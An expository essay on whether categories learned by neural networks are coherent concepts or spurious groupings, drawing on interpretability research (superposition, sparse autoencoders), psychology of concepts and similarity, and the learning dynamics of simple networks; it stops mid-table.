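# Whether the categories neural networks learn are coherent concepts or spurious groupings

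## What it means for a network to have learned a category

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. During training, the network learns to treat some inputs alike and others differently, which sorts them into groups that nobody specified. Researchers who study the insides of networks give these groups names, such as "bird", "deception" or "legal language". Whether a name fits depends partly on whether the group's members belong together at all. Psychologists were asking the same question about human categories well before large networks existed.

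A coherent category is one whose members belong together, so that the grouping makes sense and is easy to learn and use. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin's 1985 article *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* gives an example of a category that lacks this coherence, the striped things with more than one leg that weigh between 11 and 240 kg. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it groups most tigers with some armchairs. "Bird" is harder to define, yet it seems a sensible way to divide up the world. Murphy and Medin denied that similarity between members could by itself explain why one category is coherent and the other is not.

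### Concepts, categories and attributes

A category is a set of things or inputs that a person or network treats alike. A concept is the internal representation that the person or network uses to pick out that set. For example, birds form a category, and the concept is whatever in someone's head lets them recognise a bird.

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, warns that "pick out" is ambiguous. It can mean that a concept refers to certain things in the world, or that a thinker uses the concept to sort things, perhaps wrongly. For example, people who believe that arthritis can occur in muscles still have a concept that refers to a disease of the joints. Researchers can observe how a network sorts things. If an image classifier puts a cat-shaped cushion among the cats, the cushion belongs to the category the classifier has learned, whatever the classifier's internal representation refers to. What that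 representation refers to is unsettled. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what could make a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. The candidates include its relation to inputs, behaviour, training examples and other representations.

Shea also requires that a concept be able to figure in deliberate thought and recombine with other concepts. English speakers, for example, hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without needing a concept of either. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and why they behave as they do, require less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts and need not have a natural human description.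 *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) identifies concepts in practice by describing them in ordinary language. A grouping that has no name can therefore count as a concept under the survey's definition but can't be identified by the method in *Position*.

An attribute is a property of a thing, such as having wings. Psychologists usually call this a feature, but Laurence and Margolis (1999) note in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that some writers use "feature" for any component of a concept and others only for primitive sensory ones. Machine learning has added more senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that "feature" may refer to inside a network: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour). Williams and colleagues say the confusion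 comes partly from mixing up the internal component that carries information with the external property that the information is about. "Attribute" means only the external property.

### Where to look for a network's category

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and computes weighted sums of them, then often applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form an activation vector, a list of *d* numbers that can also be read as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call this space activation space in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Photographs of a sparrow and a lorry give different points. In a language model, each layer produces a vector for every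 token (a word or piece of a word).

A network's most visible learned categories are its output classes. People choose the label "bird" and attach it to the training pictures, but the network's weights determine which new pictures receive it. The learned category is everything the network labels "bird".

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They collected pictures that made a neuron fire strongly and generated images to excite it as much as possible. Some neurons in an early layer responded to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. As the researchers rotated a picture, the neuron responding to it gradually stopped firing and another, tuned to the next orientation, began to fire.

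A network may also encode a property along a direction in activation space, which need not align with the axis of any one neuron. Researchers find such directions by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. Given an activation vector *h*, a linear probe computes *w·h + b*, where *w* sets the direction and *b* the threshold. The category is the set of inputs for which the result is positive. But the labels used to train the probe come from the researcher, so a probe can find information that the network carries and never uses. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, raised this objection to probes said to read a language model's beliefs, arguing that a state must drive behaviour to count as a belief. Barez and colleagues similarly require a feature, by definition, to be causally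 relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it.

The remaining place to look for a learned category is a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each latent is a unit of the SAE that responds to certain inputs and adds one direction to the sum. Nobody supplies labels in advance.

Neurons, probes and latents all produce a number, so they define a category only after someone picks a cut-off, and that choice can change the result. For example, the images that activated curve neurons most strongly were reliably curves in the right orientation, but those that activated them moderately were poorer curves or curves at the wrong angle.

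### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit is a neuron or latent that responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting some subtle property these share, because the images constructed to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Language models have such neurons too. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who found that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to trace, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

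The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its inputs than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. A colour is stored as the sum of these arrows, each multiplied by the amount of that primary. A dark red made of one third of full red lands on (1/3, 0), but so does a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, so the two are indistinguishable. If no colour contains more than two of the three primaries, however, every point stands for exactly one colour. Superposition loses little information when the properties are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

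Small networks learn this arrangement in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to store five artificial properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

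Superposition would explain neuron 4e:55. The neuron's axis may overlap with several directions in the layer, such as one for cat faces and another for car fronts. The neuron's category would then be odd even though each direction represents a coherent one. Barez and colleagues stress that this explanation is still a conjecture for large language models. They cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

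### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the meaningful units are directions, one needs a way to find them without knowing beforehand what they stand for. An SAE tries to do this by compressing nothing and rationing instead: it may have far more latents than the layer has neurons, but only a few may be active for any one input. In the form that Peng and colleagues describe, with *h* for the activation vector (*d* numbers) and *z* for the latents (*M* numbers, with *M* usually larger than *d*), the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are

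$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder subtracts an offset from *h*, forms *M* weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as *ĥ*. Each column of the matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one latent's direction, which the decoder adds in proportion to that latent's activation. Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by *λ*, and a larger *λ* pushes more of them to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *K* largest activations.

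The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains no term for meaning. Researchers hope its latents will match concepts because a whole body of text touches on many concepts while a single sentence touches on few. The latents are named after training. A language model receives texts that activate a latent strongly and texts that do not, and proposes what the first group has in common. A score then measures how well this description agrees with the latent's activity. The examples that Peng and colleagues collect include a latent labelled "Byzantine Empire", which fires on English, French and Spanish passages, and one for "something that ends in 'it'". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that an SAE's dictionary is only one of several possible ways to divide up the same activations.

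### Three ways a category can fail

A spurious grouping is a learned category that is not the concept people take it for. This can happen in three different ways.

The members of a gerrymandered category share nothing relevant except being grouped together, as in an arbitrary "A or B". One example is the category of cat parts and car fronts that neuron 4e:55 responds to.

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the intended category only by accident in the training data, though the cue may be coherent in itself. Suppose that nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. A network can then score well on "cow" by detecting grass, but it would fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for differences like the one between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector".

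A method artefact is a grouping that comes from the interpretability method or its scoring rather than from anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with random ones and then applied SAEs. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the readable groupings must have come from elsewhere, such as regularities in the text or the workings of the SAE. This comparison uses a null baseline, which is the same measurement made on something known to lack the learned structure, such as random labels or random weights.

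### Coherent, correct and familiar

Of these failures, only gerrymandering involves an incoherent category. Grass is a coherent category, and the mistake is calling it "cow". A latent that fires on a single word in an untrained network may also be coherent, but it would be wrong to say the network learned it.

A network can also learn a category correctly when the category is not coherent, so high accuracy is poor evidence of coherence. For example, someone could label thousands of objects by Murphy and Medin's rule about stripes, legs and weight, and train a network on them until it made no errors. Its output class would still group tigers with armchairs, which have little in common beyond fitting the rule.

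A coherent category does not have to be one that people already know. InceptionV1 contains neurons, called high-low frequency detectors, that respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch of the image and smooth, blurry content on the other. No one had thought to look for these neurons, and they puzzled Olah and colleagues at first. The network probably learned them because this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Like the curve neurons, they come in families that cover different orientations.

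Words are an unreliable guide to whether a category is coherent. "Bank" is one word for lenders and for the edges of rivers, which have little in common. One of the latents in Peng and colleagues' collection is labeled "a person named Katie or Kathryn", which looks like an arbitrary "A or B" but describes variants of one name. Other categories have no single word and take a whole phrase to describe, like Laurence and Margolis's birds that eat reddish worms in the early morning hours.

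Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining what a network's features are. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", though it looks like a mixture of two. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might have learned about chemical structure that chemists don't know. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

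## Similarity between members, and why it is not enough

The obvious reason to group robins with sparrows is that they are alike. Psychologists took some time to build a theory on similarity. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, recount that mid-twentieth-century laboratory studies used artificial categories with strict definitions, such as any figure that is both red and striped. Researchers mostly either ignored everyday categories or assumed that they had strict definitions too. In the early 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that most everyday categories have no such definition.

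### Family resemblance, typicality and the basic level

Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed in 1975 that everyday categories have a family resemblance structure. Something belongs to a category if it has enough of the attributes that are common among the members, but no single attribute has to be shared by all of them. Some members should therefore be better examples than others. Canaries fly and sing, and penguins do neither, so canaries should be the more typical birds. Rosch and Mervis found that people's ratings of how typical a member is correlate highly with the number of characteristic attributes it has. They then created artificial categories with this structure and found typicality effects there too.

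A robin is also a bird and an animal, so a theory of coherence should explain why some of these levels come more naturally than others. Rosch, Mervis and three colleagues argued in 1976 that people favour a middle level, called the basic level. Adults prefer basic-level names such as "bird", children learn those categories first, and people sort things into them fastest. The proposed explanation is that basic-level categories best balance similarity among their members with difference from neighbouring categories. Birds, for example, are very similar to each other and quite unlike fish. Rosch's group traced these clusters to attributes that tend to occur together, such as feathers and nesting in trees.

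### Cue validity and category validity

Each goal corresponds to a conditional probability. Cue validity is P(category | attribute), the probability that something with the attribute belongs to the category. It is high when the attribute sets the category apart from everything else. Category validity is P(attribute | category), the probability that a member of the category has the attribute. It is high when most members share the attribute. An example with six objects shows how the two behave.

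| Object | Flies | Has feathers | Has eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Robin 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes |
| Bat | yes | no | yes |
| Trout | no | no | yes |
| Drone | yes | no | no |

Four of the objects fly and two of those are robins, so the cue validity of flying for "robin" is 2/4. Both robins fly, so the category validity of flying for "robin" is 2/2. The other values are calculated the same way.

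| Measure | Attribute | Robin | Bird | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity | Flies | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| | Has feathers | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| | Has eyes | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| | *Average* | *0.52* | *0.70* | *0.92* |
| Category validity | Flies | 2/2 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| | Has feathers | 2/2 | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| | Has eyes | 2/2 | 3/3 | 5/5 |
| | *Average* | *1.00* | *0.89* | *0.73* |

Cue validity never falls as a category widens. Every robin is a bird, so a feathered thing is at least as likely to be a bird as a robin. The category "object" would score 1 on every attribute. Category validity is highest at the opposite extreme, because a category with a single member scores 1 on every attribute that member has. Neither measure ranks "bird" above both broader and narrower categories, even though people find that level the most natural.

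One could multiply the two measures. For feathers, the product is 0.67 for robins, 1 for birds and 0.6 for animals, so the basic level scores highest. For eyes, it is 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so the broadest category again scores highest. The result depends on which attributes are in the table, and the two formulas don't determine which ones should be.

### The argument against similarity

In a 1985 article, Murphy and Medin turned this dependence into a general objection. Any two things share an unlimited number of attributes. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on. Satosi Watanabe's theorem of the ugly duckling makes the same point with a finite list of attributes. If being in any given group of objects counts as an attribute, the six objects in the table can form 2⁶ = 64 groups, and any two of them appear together in exactly 2⁴ = 16. So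 a robin and a drone share as many attributes as the two robins do.

Some attributes must therefore count for more than others. A simple way to write this is to add up the weights of the attributes that *x* and *y* share:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{k \,\in\, A_x \cap A_y} w_k$$

Here *A<sub>x</sub>* is the set of attributes that *x* has and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of attribute *k*. A zebra and a horse share hooves, a mane, a tail and a diet of grass, while a zebra and a barber pole share stripes. If every attribute has a weight of 1, the zebra is more like the horse, by 4 to 1, but raising the weight of stripes to 5 makes it more like the barber pole, by 5 to 4. Murphy and Medin used this example to show that similarity is undefined until someone fixes the weights.

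The weights also change with the situation. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, the most common choice was Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the most common choice was Hungary. People seem to have compared the countries by politics when two of the options were communist, and by geography when two were Nordic.

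"Birds form a category because they are similar" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out which respects they are similar in and how much each one matters. If the answer is "the respects that matter for being a bird", the explanation presupposes the category it was supposed to explain. Murphy and Medin concluded that something other than similarity selects the attributes and their weights, and proposed that people's theories about the world do this.

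Defenders of similarity can reply that human senses limit which attributes people compare. The senses respond to shape, colour, sound and movement, and no one perceives that a plum weighs less than 10,001 kg. I think this reply answers the example of plums and lawnmowers, and much of the barber pole example, since anyone who sees a zebra's stripes also sees its legs and head.

The reply also explains how a child who knows no biology can group robins with sparrows. It is less able to explain categories that people keep despite appearances, such as the one that groups whales with bats rather than sharks. It does not apply to Tversky's experiment, in which people compared countries by name and had nothing to look at.

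Categories built for a purpose are even harder to explain by similarity. Lawrence Barsalou called them ad hoc categories in 1983, and Medin and Rips give the example of things to bring on a night fishing trip, which include a fishing rod, a tackle box, mosquito repellent and a flashlight. A flashlight is normally more like a desk lamp than like mosquito repellent, but here it belongs with the repellent. The grouping looks arbitrary unless you know about the trip. Barsalou also found that people rate some members of ad hoc categories as better examples than others, just as they do with birds, so a gradient of typicality doesn't prove that a category is based on overall resemblance.

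### Whether language models group things as people do

The similarity of two inputs to a trained network has a definite value, which researchers usually compute as the dot product or the cosine of their activation vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training determines which attributes count toward similarity and how heavily, much as the senses do for people, but the network's attributes and weightings may differ from people's. Researchers can test this by giving networks the same similarity tasks that psychologists give people.

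Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared people with GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. They used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and measured similarity in three ways. Belgian students had listed attributes for each item in Dutch, and four raters had checked which attributes applied to which items. Eighteen American online workers judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Another ten workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs on a seven-point scale. The researchers built a three-dimensional map of the 30 items from each task, then calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by the distances on another.

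| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists and three-word choices | 96% | 72% |
| Attribute lists and pair ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Three-word choices and pair ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human maps agreed well despite the differences in task, language and country. Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may lack a stable conceptual core that drives its behaviour across tasks. But both of its low figures involve the pair ratings, and its other two maps agreed with each other as well as the two least consistent human maps did. GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The attribute lists also illustrate Murphy and Medin's point about counting. GPT-3's own lists yielded 786 matches between items and attributes, but it affirmed 7,845 when the researchers asked it about every possible combination.

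By contrast, the later paper *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that when language models inferred concepts from examples in the prompt, their representations converged on a shared structure that did not depend on context and that predicted human similarity judgements. The two results are compatible, since a model can have a stable internal structure and still give inconsistent ratings when asked.

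In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal representations with human categories. They digitised three classic studies by Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories with human ratings of typicality. They took vectors for these words from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured the match between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the network and about 0.55 at each model's best layer.

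Larger models did not reliably score higher. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, came close to the best scores of modern language models. So a network needs little more than patterns of word use to recover the rough boundaries of "furniture" or "bird".

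Shani and colleagues also tested typicality by measuring how close each item's vector was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlating the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most decoder models, the type that generates text. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality than the input vectors. This shows that the distance between two word vectors is a poor guide to typicality, though a model might encode typicality in some other way. The study left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their internal vectors are not public.

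The paper's broader claim is that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. It bases this on a score that adds the information needed to specify an item's cluster to the spread of vectors within clusters, where a lower total counts as more efficient. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the comparison was likely to favour the models' clusters, because k-means chooses clusters to minimise that spread, while people did not use a model's vectors to form their categories.

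### Odd-one-out experiments with vision models

Similarity studies of images often use an odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and decides which two are most alike. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two, so many such choices show how similar two objects seem across contexts. Researchers can also run the task on a network by taking its activation vectors for the three images, finding the pair with the largest dot product and counting the remaining image as the odd one out.

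Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a vision model's training data and objective affected its agreement with human similarity judgements much more than its size and architecture, which had essentially no effect. The models represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, asked which attributes the choices depended on. They had 4.7 million human judgements on 1,854 objects, and generated 20 million choices from VGG-16, an image classifier, using 24,102 pictures of the same objects. From each set of choices, they derived a short list of positive numbers for every object, one for each dimension that helped to predict the choices. This gave 68 dimensions for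 people and 70 for the network. The human and network similarities between objects correlated at 0.55.

Experts then classified the dimensions without knowing which came from humans and which from the network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what kind of thing an object is. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed. Even dimensions that seemed to match did not cover the same things. The network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Heat maps and generated images had seemed to confirm the labels people gave to the network's dimensions, and only the direct comparison with human dimensions revealed the mismatch.

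Du and colleagues (2024) ran the task on language models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to the summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 on the same number of objects and obtained 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". Xinhua (2025) reported that models trained on images as well as text matched human choices more consistently.

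How well a network agrees with people also depends on how far apart the objects are. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of trio. Guessing would match the majority choice 33% of the time. When the trio tested the boundary of a category, image classifiers and models trained to match images with captions agreed with the majority 82% to 94% of the time, compared with 89% for individual people. When all three objects came from one category, most models scored 46% to 58%, compared with 66% for people. When the objects came from broadly different categories, the models scored 36% to 57%, compared with 62% for people. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

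These vision models divided images into categories much as people do, but they did not relate the categories to each other as people do. ViT-B, an image classifier, represented pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds. After Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the models on simulated human judgements of similarity, the representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. The retrained models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of classifying images from one labelled example per class. Human-like similarities were therefore useful for learning the categories that people care about.

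### What agreement with people can establish

When a network and people judge the same things to be similar, that is evidence that the network's groupings overlap with ones people already find coherent, but weaker evidence that it groups things for the same reasons. Mahner and colleagues tested the reasons by removing one dimension at a time and recording how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizeable fraction of trios, people and VGG-16 picked the same odd one out using different dimensions. As with the cow on a beach, the difference may show only on unusual pictures.

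The choice of test items also limits the evidence. Shani and colleagues used words from established categories such as furniture and clothing, and the image studies used everyday objects. Such tests can show whether a network has recovered familiar categories, but they will rarely reveal a gerrymandered one, because they only check for categories people already recognise. When researchers instead derive dimensions from a network's own behaviour, some are hard to describe. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used language models to describe 1,059 such dimensions from the images that scored highest on them. Claude Sonnet 5 described one as a miscellaneous collection with "no single consistent theme". That dimension might be gerrymandered, or it might follow a regularity that neither people nor Claude noticed.

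Disagreement with people doesn't prove incoherence either, since a person sorting photographs by appearance might also put ViT-B's lizards with the plants.

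## Attributes that vary together, and how fast networks learn them

A theory based on similarity needs a way to weight attributes, and one option is to weight each by how strongly it goes with others. Rosch's group had already traced everyday categories to attributes that tend to occur together. The covariation account defines a category as coherent to the extent that knowing one attribute of a thing lets you predict others. Something with feathers probably has a beak and lays eggs, while something red could be almost anything. "Feathered" therefore gets more weight than "red" without anyone having to decide this beforehand.

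Attributes can vary together across categories or within one. Across all animals, feathers and beaks vary together because birds have both and most other animals have neither. This covariation separates birds from other animals. Within birds, almost all have both, but beak shape varies with diet. For example, a long, slender beak suggests that a bird feeds on nectar. This kind of covariation helps predict how one bird differs from another.

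### A measure based on principal components

Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024), in *Conceptual Coherence*, begin with covariation inside the category. They treat each member as a point in a space whose dimensions are attributes such as size or sweetness, and then apply principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data. The first principal component is the line through the average member along which the members differ most. The second is the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the variances along these lines are λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λ<sub>d</sub>, the coherence of the category is the share that belongs to the first:

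$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors give the example of a set of strawberries described by colour, taste and size. These attributes vary together, so the points form a long, thin cloud, and the line along its length captures considerably more of the variation than the other two principal components combined. They interpret this line as ripeness. A single number for a strawberry's ripeness is therefore enough to make a good guess at all three attributes.

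With two attributes, the measure depends only on their correlation *r*, if both have a variance of 1. The variances along the two components are then 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, so for a positive correlation the first component's share of the total variance is (1 + *r*)/2. A correlation of 0.8 gives a coherence of 0.9, a perfect correlation gives 1, and unrelated attributes give 0.5. The largest of *d* shares is never smaller than the average share, 1/*d*, so the paper is wrong to claim that randomly scattered points would score 0. Subtracting 1/*d* and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1 would fix the problem, and for two attributes the corrected score is *r*.

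A more serious difficulty is that Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors weight each attribute by its salience, meaning how much it matters for the concept, but don't give all attributes the same variance. Two uncorrelated attributes with variances of 9 and 1 then score 0.9, the same as two attributes with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. A box of nails that differ greatly in length and slightly in colour would count as highly coherent, even though a nail's length is unrelated to its colour.

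They accept unequal variances because of categories such as "tiger". Tigers differ so little in most respects that there is almost nothing to correlate, yet the category seems very coherent. They solve this by measuring variation from a point outside the category, which they call the universal prototype, or failing that, from the average of all objects. From that point, all tigers lie far away in the same direction, so the first component is strong. The measure then also reflects what sets tigers apart from other things.

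### A gerrymandered category with a high score

A measure of coherence should give a low score to an arbitrary "A or B". Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors don't try this, but the calculation is short. Take a category that consists of two unrelated round clusters, like the cat parts and car fronts that excite neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Their centres lie at distance *a* on either side of the category's average, and each cluster has variance *s*² in each of *d* dimensions. The variance is *a*² + *s*² along the line that joins the centres and *s*² in every other dimension, so

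$$\text{coherence} = \frac{a^2 + s^2}{a^2 + d\,s^2}$$

For *a* = 5, *s* = 1 and *d* = 10, the score is 26/35, or 0.74. Each cluster alone, measured from its own centre, has a score of 1/10, so joining two unrelated clusters makes the score about seven times as high.

The score is high because the attributes of this category covary. Anything in it that has whiskers also has fur and lacks headlights. One attribute predicts many others, but only because it shows which of the two clusters a thing comes from. A strong first component can therefore be a reason to split a category.

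One possible reply is that the framework already excludes the example, because it requires a concept to occupy a convex region, where anything lying between two members is also a member, and there is a wide gap between the cats and the cars. In that case, convexity rules out the gerrymandered category and the principal component contributes nothing. Another reply is to give the dimension that separates the clusters a salience of zero, which would lower the score to 1/9. Someone would then have to explain why that dimension doesn't matter, which is the problem Murphy and Medin raised about similarity.

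Measuring from the universal prototype works better. With the prototype at distance 5, a single cluster scores 0.74 instead of 0.1. If a second cluster lies at the same distance but at right angles to the first, the two together score only 0.39, so the arbitrary union now ranks below its parts. This doesn't work when the clusters lie on opposite sides of the prototype, because the union then scores 0.74, the same as each cluster alone. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to a right angle, so most arbitrary unions would score low. But the result depends on where the prototype is, and Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors admit that the prototype may be elusive.

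### Why networks learn clusters of attributes first

Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, tested whether a network learns attributes that vary together before it learns others. They used a small network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed. It takes an item and a context as input, such as "pine" and "has", and learns to switch on the outputs for the item's attributes in that context.

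They invented 16 items with six attributes each. Three of each item's attributes formed a cluster that always occurred together. For example, items 1 to 4 all had attributes A, B and C, and items 5 to 8 all had D, E and F. Each item's other three attributes were scattered across items, and no two of them reliably occurred together. Every attribute belonged to exactly four items, so differences in frequency could not affect the speed of learning.

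The network quickly learned the clustered attributes of all 16 items but took much longer to learn the scattered ones. Its internal representations also came to group the items by cluster. Rogers and McClelland attribute this to how training reduces error. If the network represents items 1 to 4 alike, its predictions of attributes A, B and C all improve. One of the scattered attributes belonged to items 3, 6, 10 and 13. Representing those four alike would improve predictions of that attribute but make their other attributes harder to predict.

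A second simulation included pairs of attributes that were perfectly correlated with each other but unrelated to any other attribute. The network learned these pairs faster than the scattered attributes but much more slowly than the clusters. Learning speed therefore depends on how many attributes vary together, as well as how strongly any two of them are correlated.

People may learn in a similar way. Rogers and McClelland cite a 1996 experiment in which Dorrit Billman and James Knutson showed people drawings of invented creatures in which two attributes were strongly correlated. For some participants, these two attributes were also correlated with two others. Those participants were considerably more likely to judge that a new drawing with the familiar pair showed the same kind of creature they had seen before.

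Learning clusters first can also produce errors. Rogers and McClelland trained the network on plants and animals that included a pine, the only plant in the set without leaves. Partway through training, the network strongly predicted that the pine had leaves, although it had already received the correct answer 150 times. The network still represented all the plants in much the same way, so what it learned about the others carried over to the pine. The error faded as the network came to represent the pine differently from the other plants.

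### The mathematics of a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found the same order of learning in a network simple enough to solve exactly. An input vector *x* identifies an item. The weight matrix *W*₁ maps *x* to a hidden layer, and *W*₂ maps the hidden layer to predicted attributes, so ŷ = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The network is linear because it has no ReLU or similar function between the two matrices. A single matrix could compute the same predictions, but it would not learn them in the same order.

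What the network learns depends on how strongly each attribute goes with each item in the training data. The matrix Σ<sup>yx</sup> records these input-output correlations, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into separate patterns, or modes:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^{T}$$

Each mode links a set of items, described by *v*<sup>α</sup>, to a set of attributes, described by *u*<sup>α</sup>. The singular value *s*<sub>α</sub> is the strength of the link. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates the animals from the plants. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon, and the oak from the rose.

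During training, the network builds up each mode from almost nothing to its full strength *s*. The current strength *a* is the product of two weights, *w*₁ in the first layer and *w*₂ in the second. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other one and to the remaining error:

$$\tau \frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - w_1 w_2), \qquad \tau \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - w_1 w_2)$$

Here τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the equations combine into one:

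$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

While *a* is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, so the stronger modes pull far ahead. Growth then levels off as *a* approaches *s*. Starting from a small value ε, the time a mode takes to come within ε of its full strength is approximately

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

In a network with one layer, the equation is τ *db*/*dt* = *s* − *b*, where *b* is the strength of the mode. Every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in each unit of time, so the learning time is τ ln(*s*/ε), which hardly depends on *s*.

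A small table of items shows how large the difference can be.

| Item | Feathers | Wings | Beak | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
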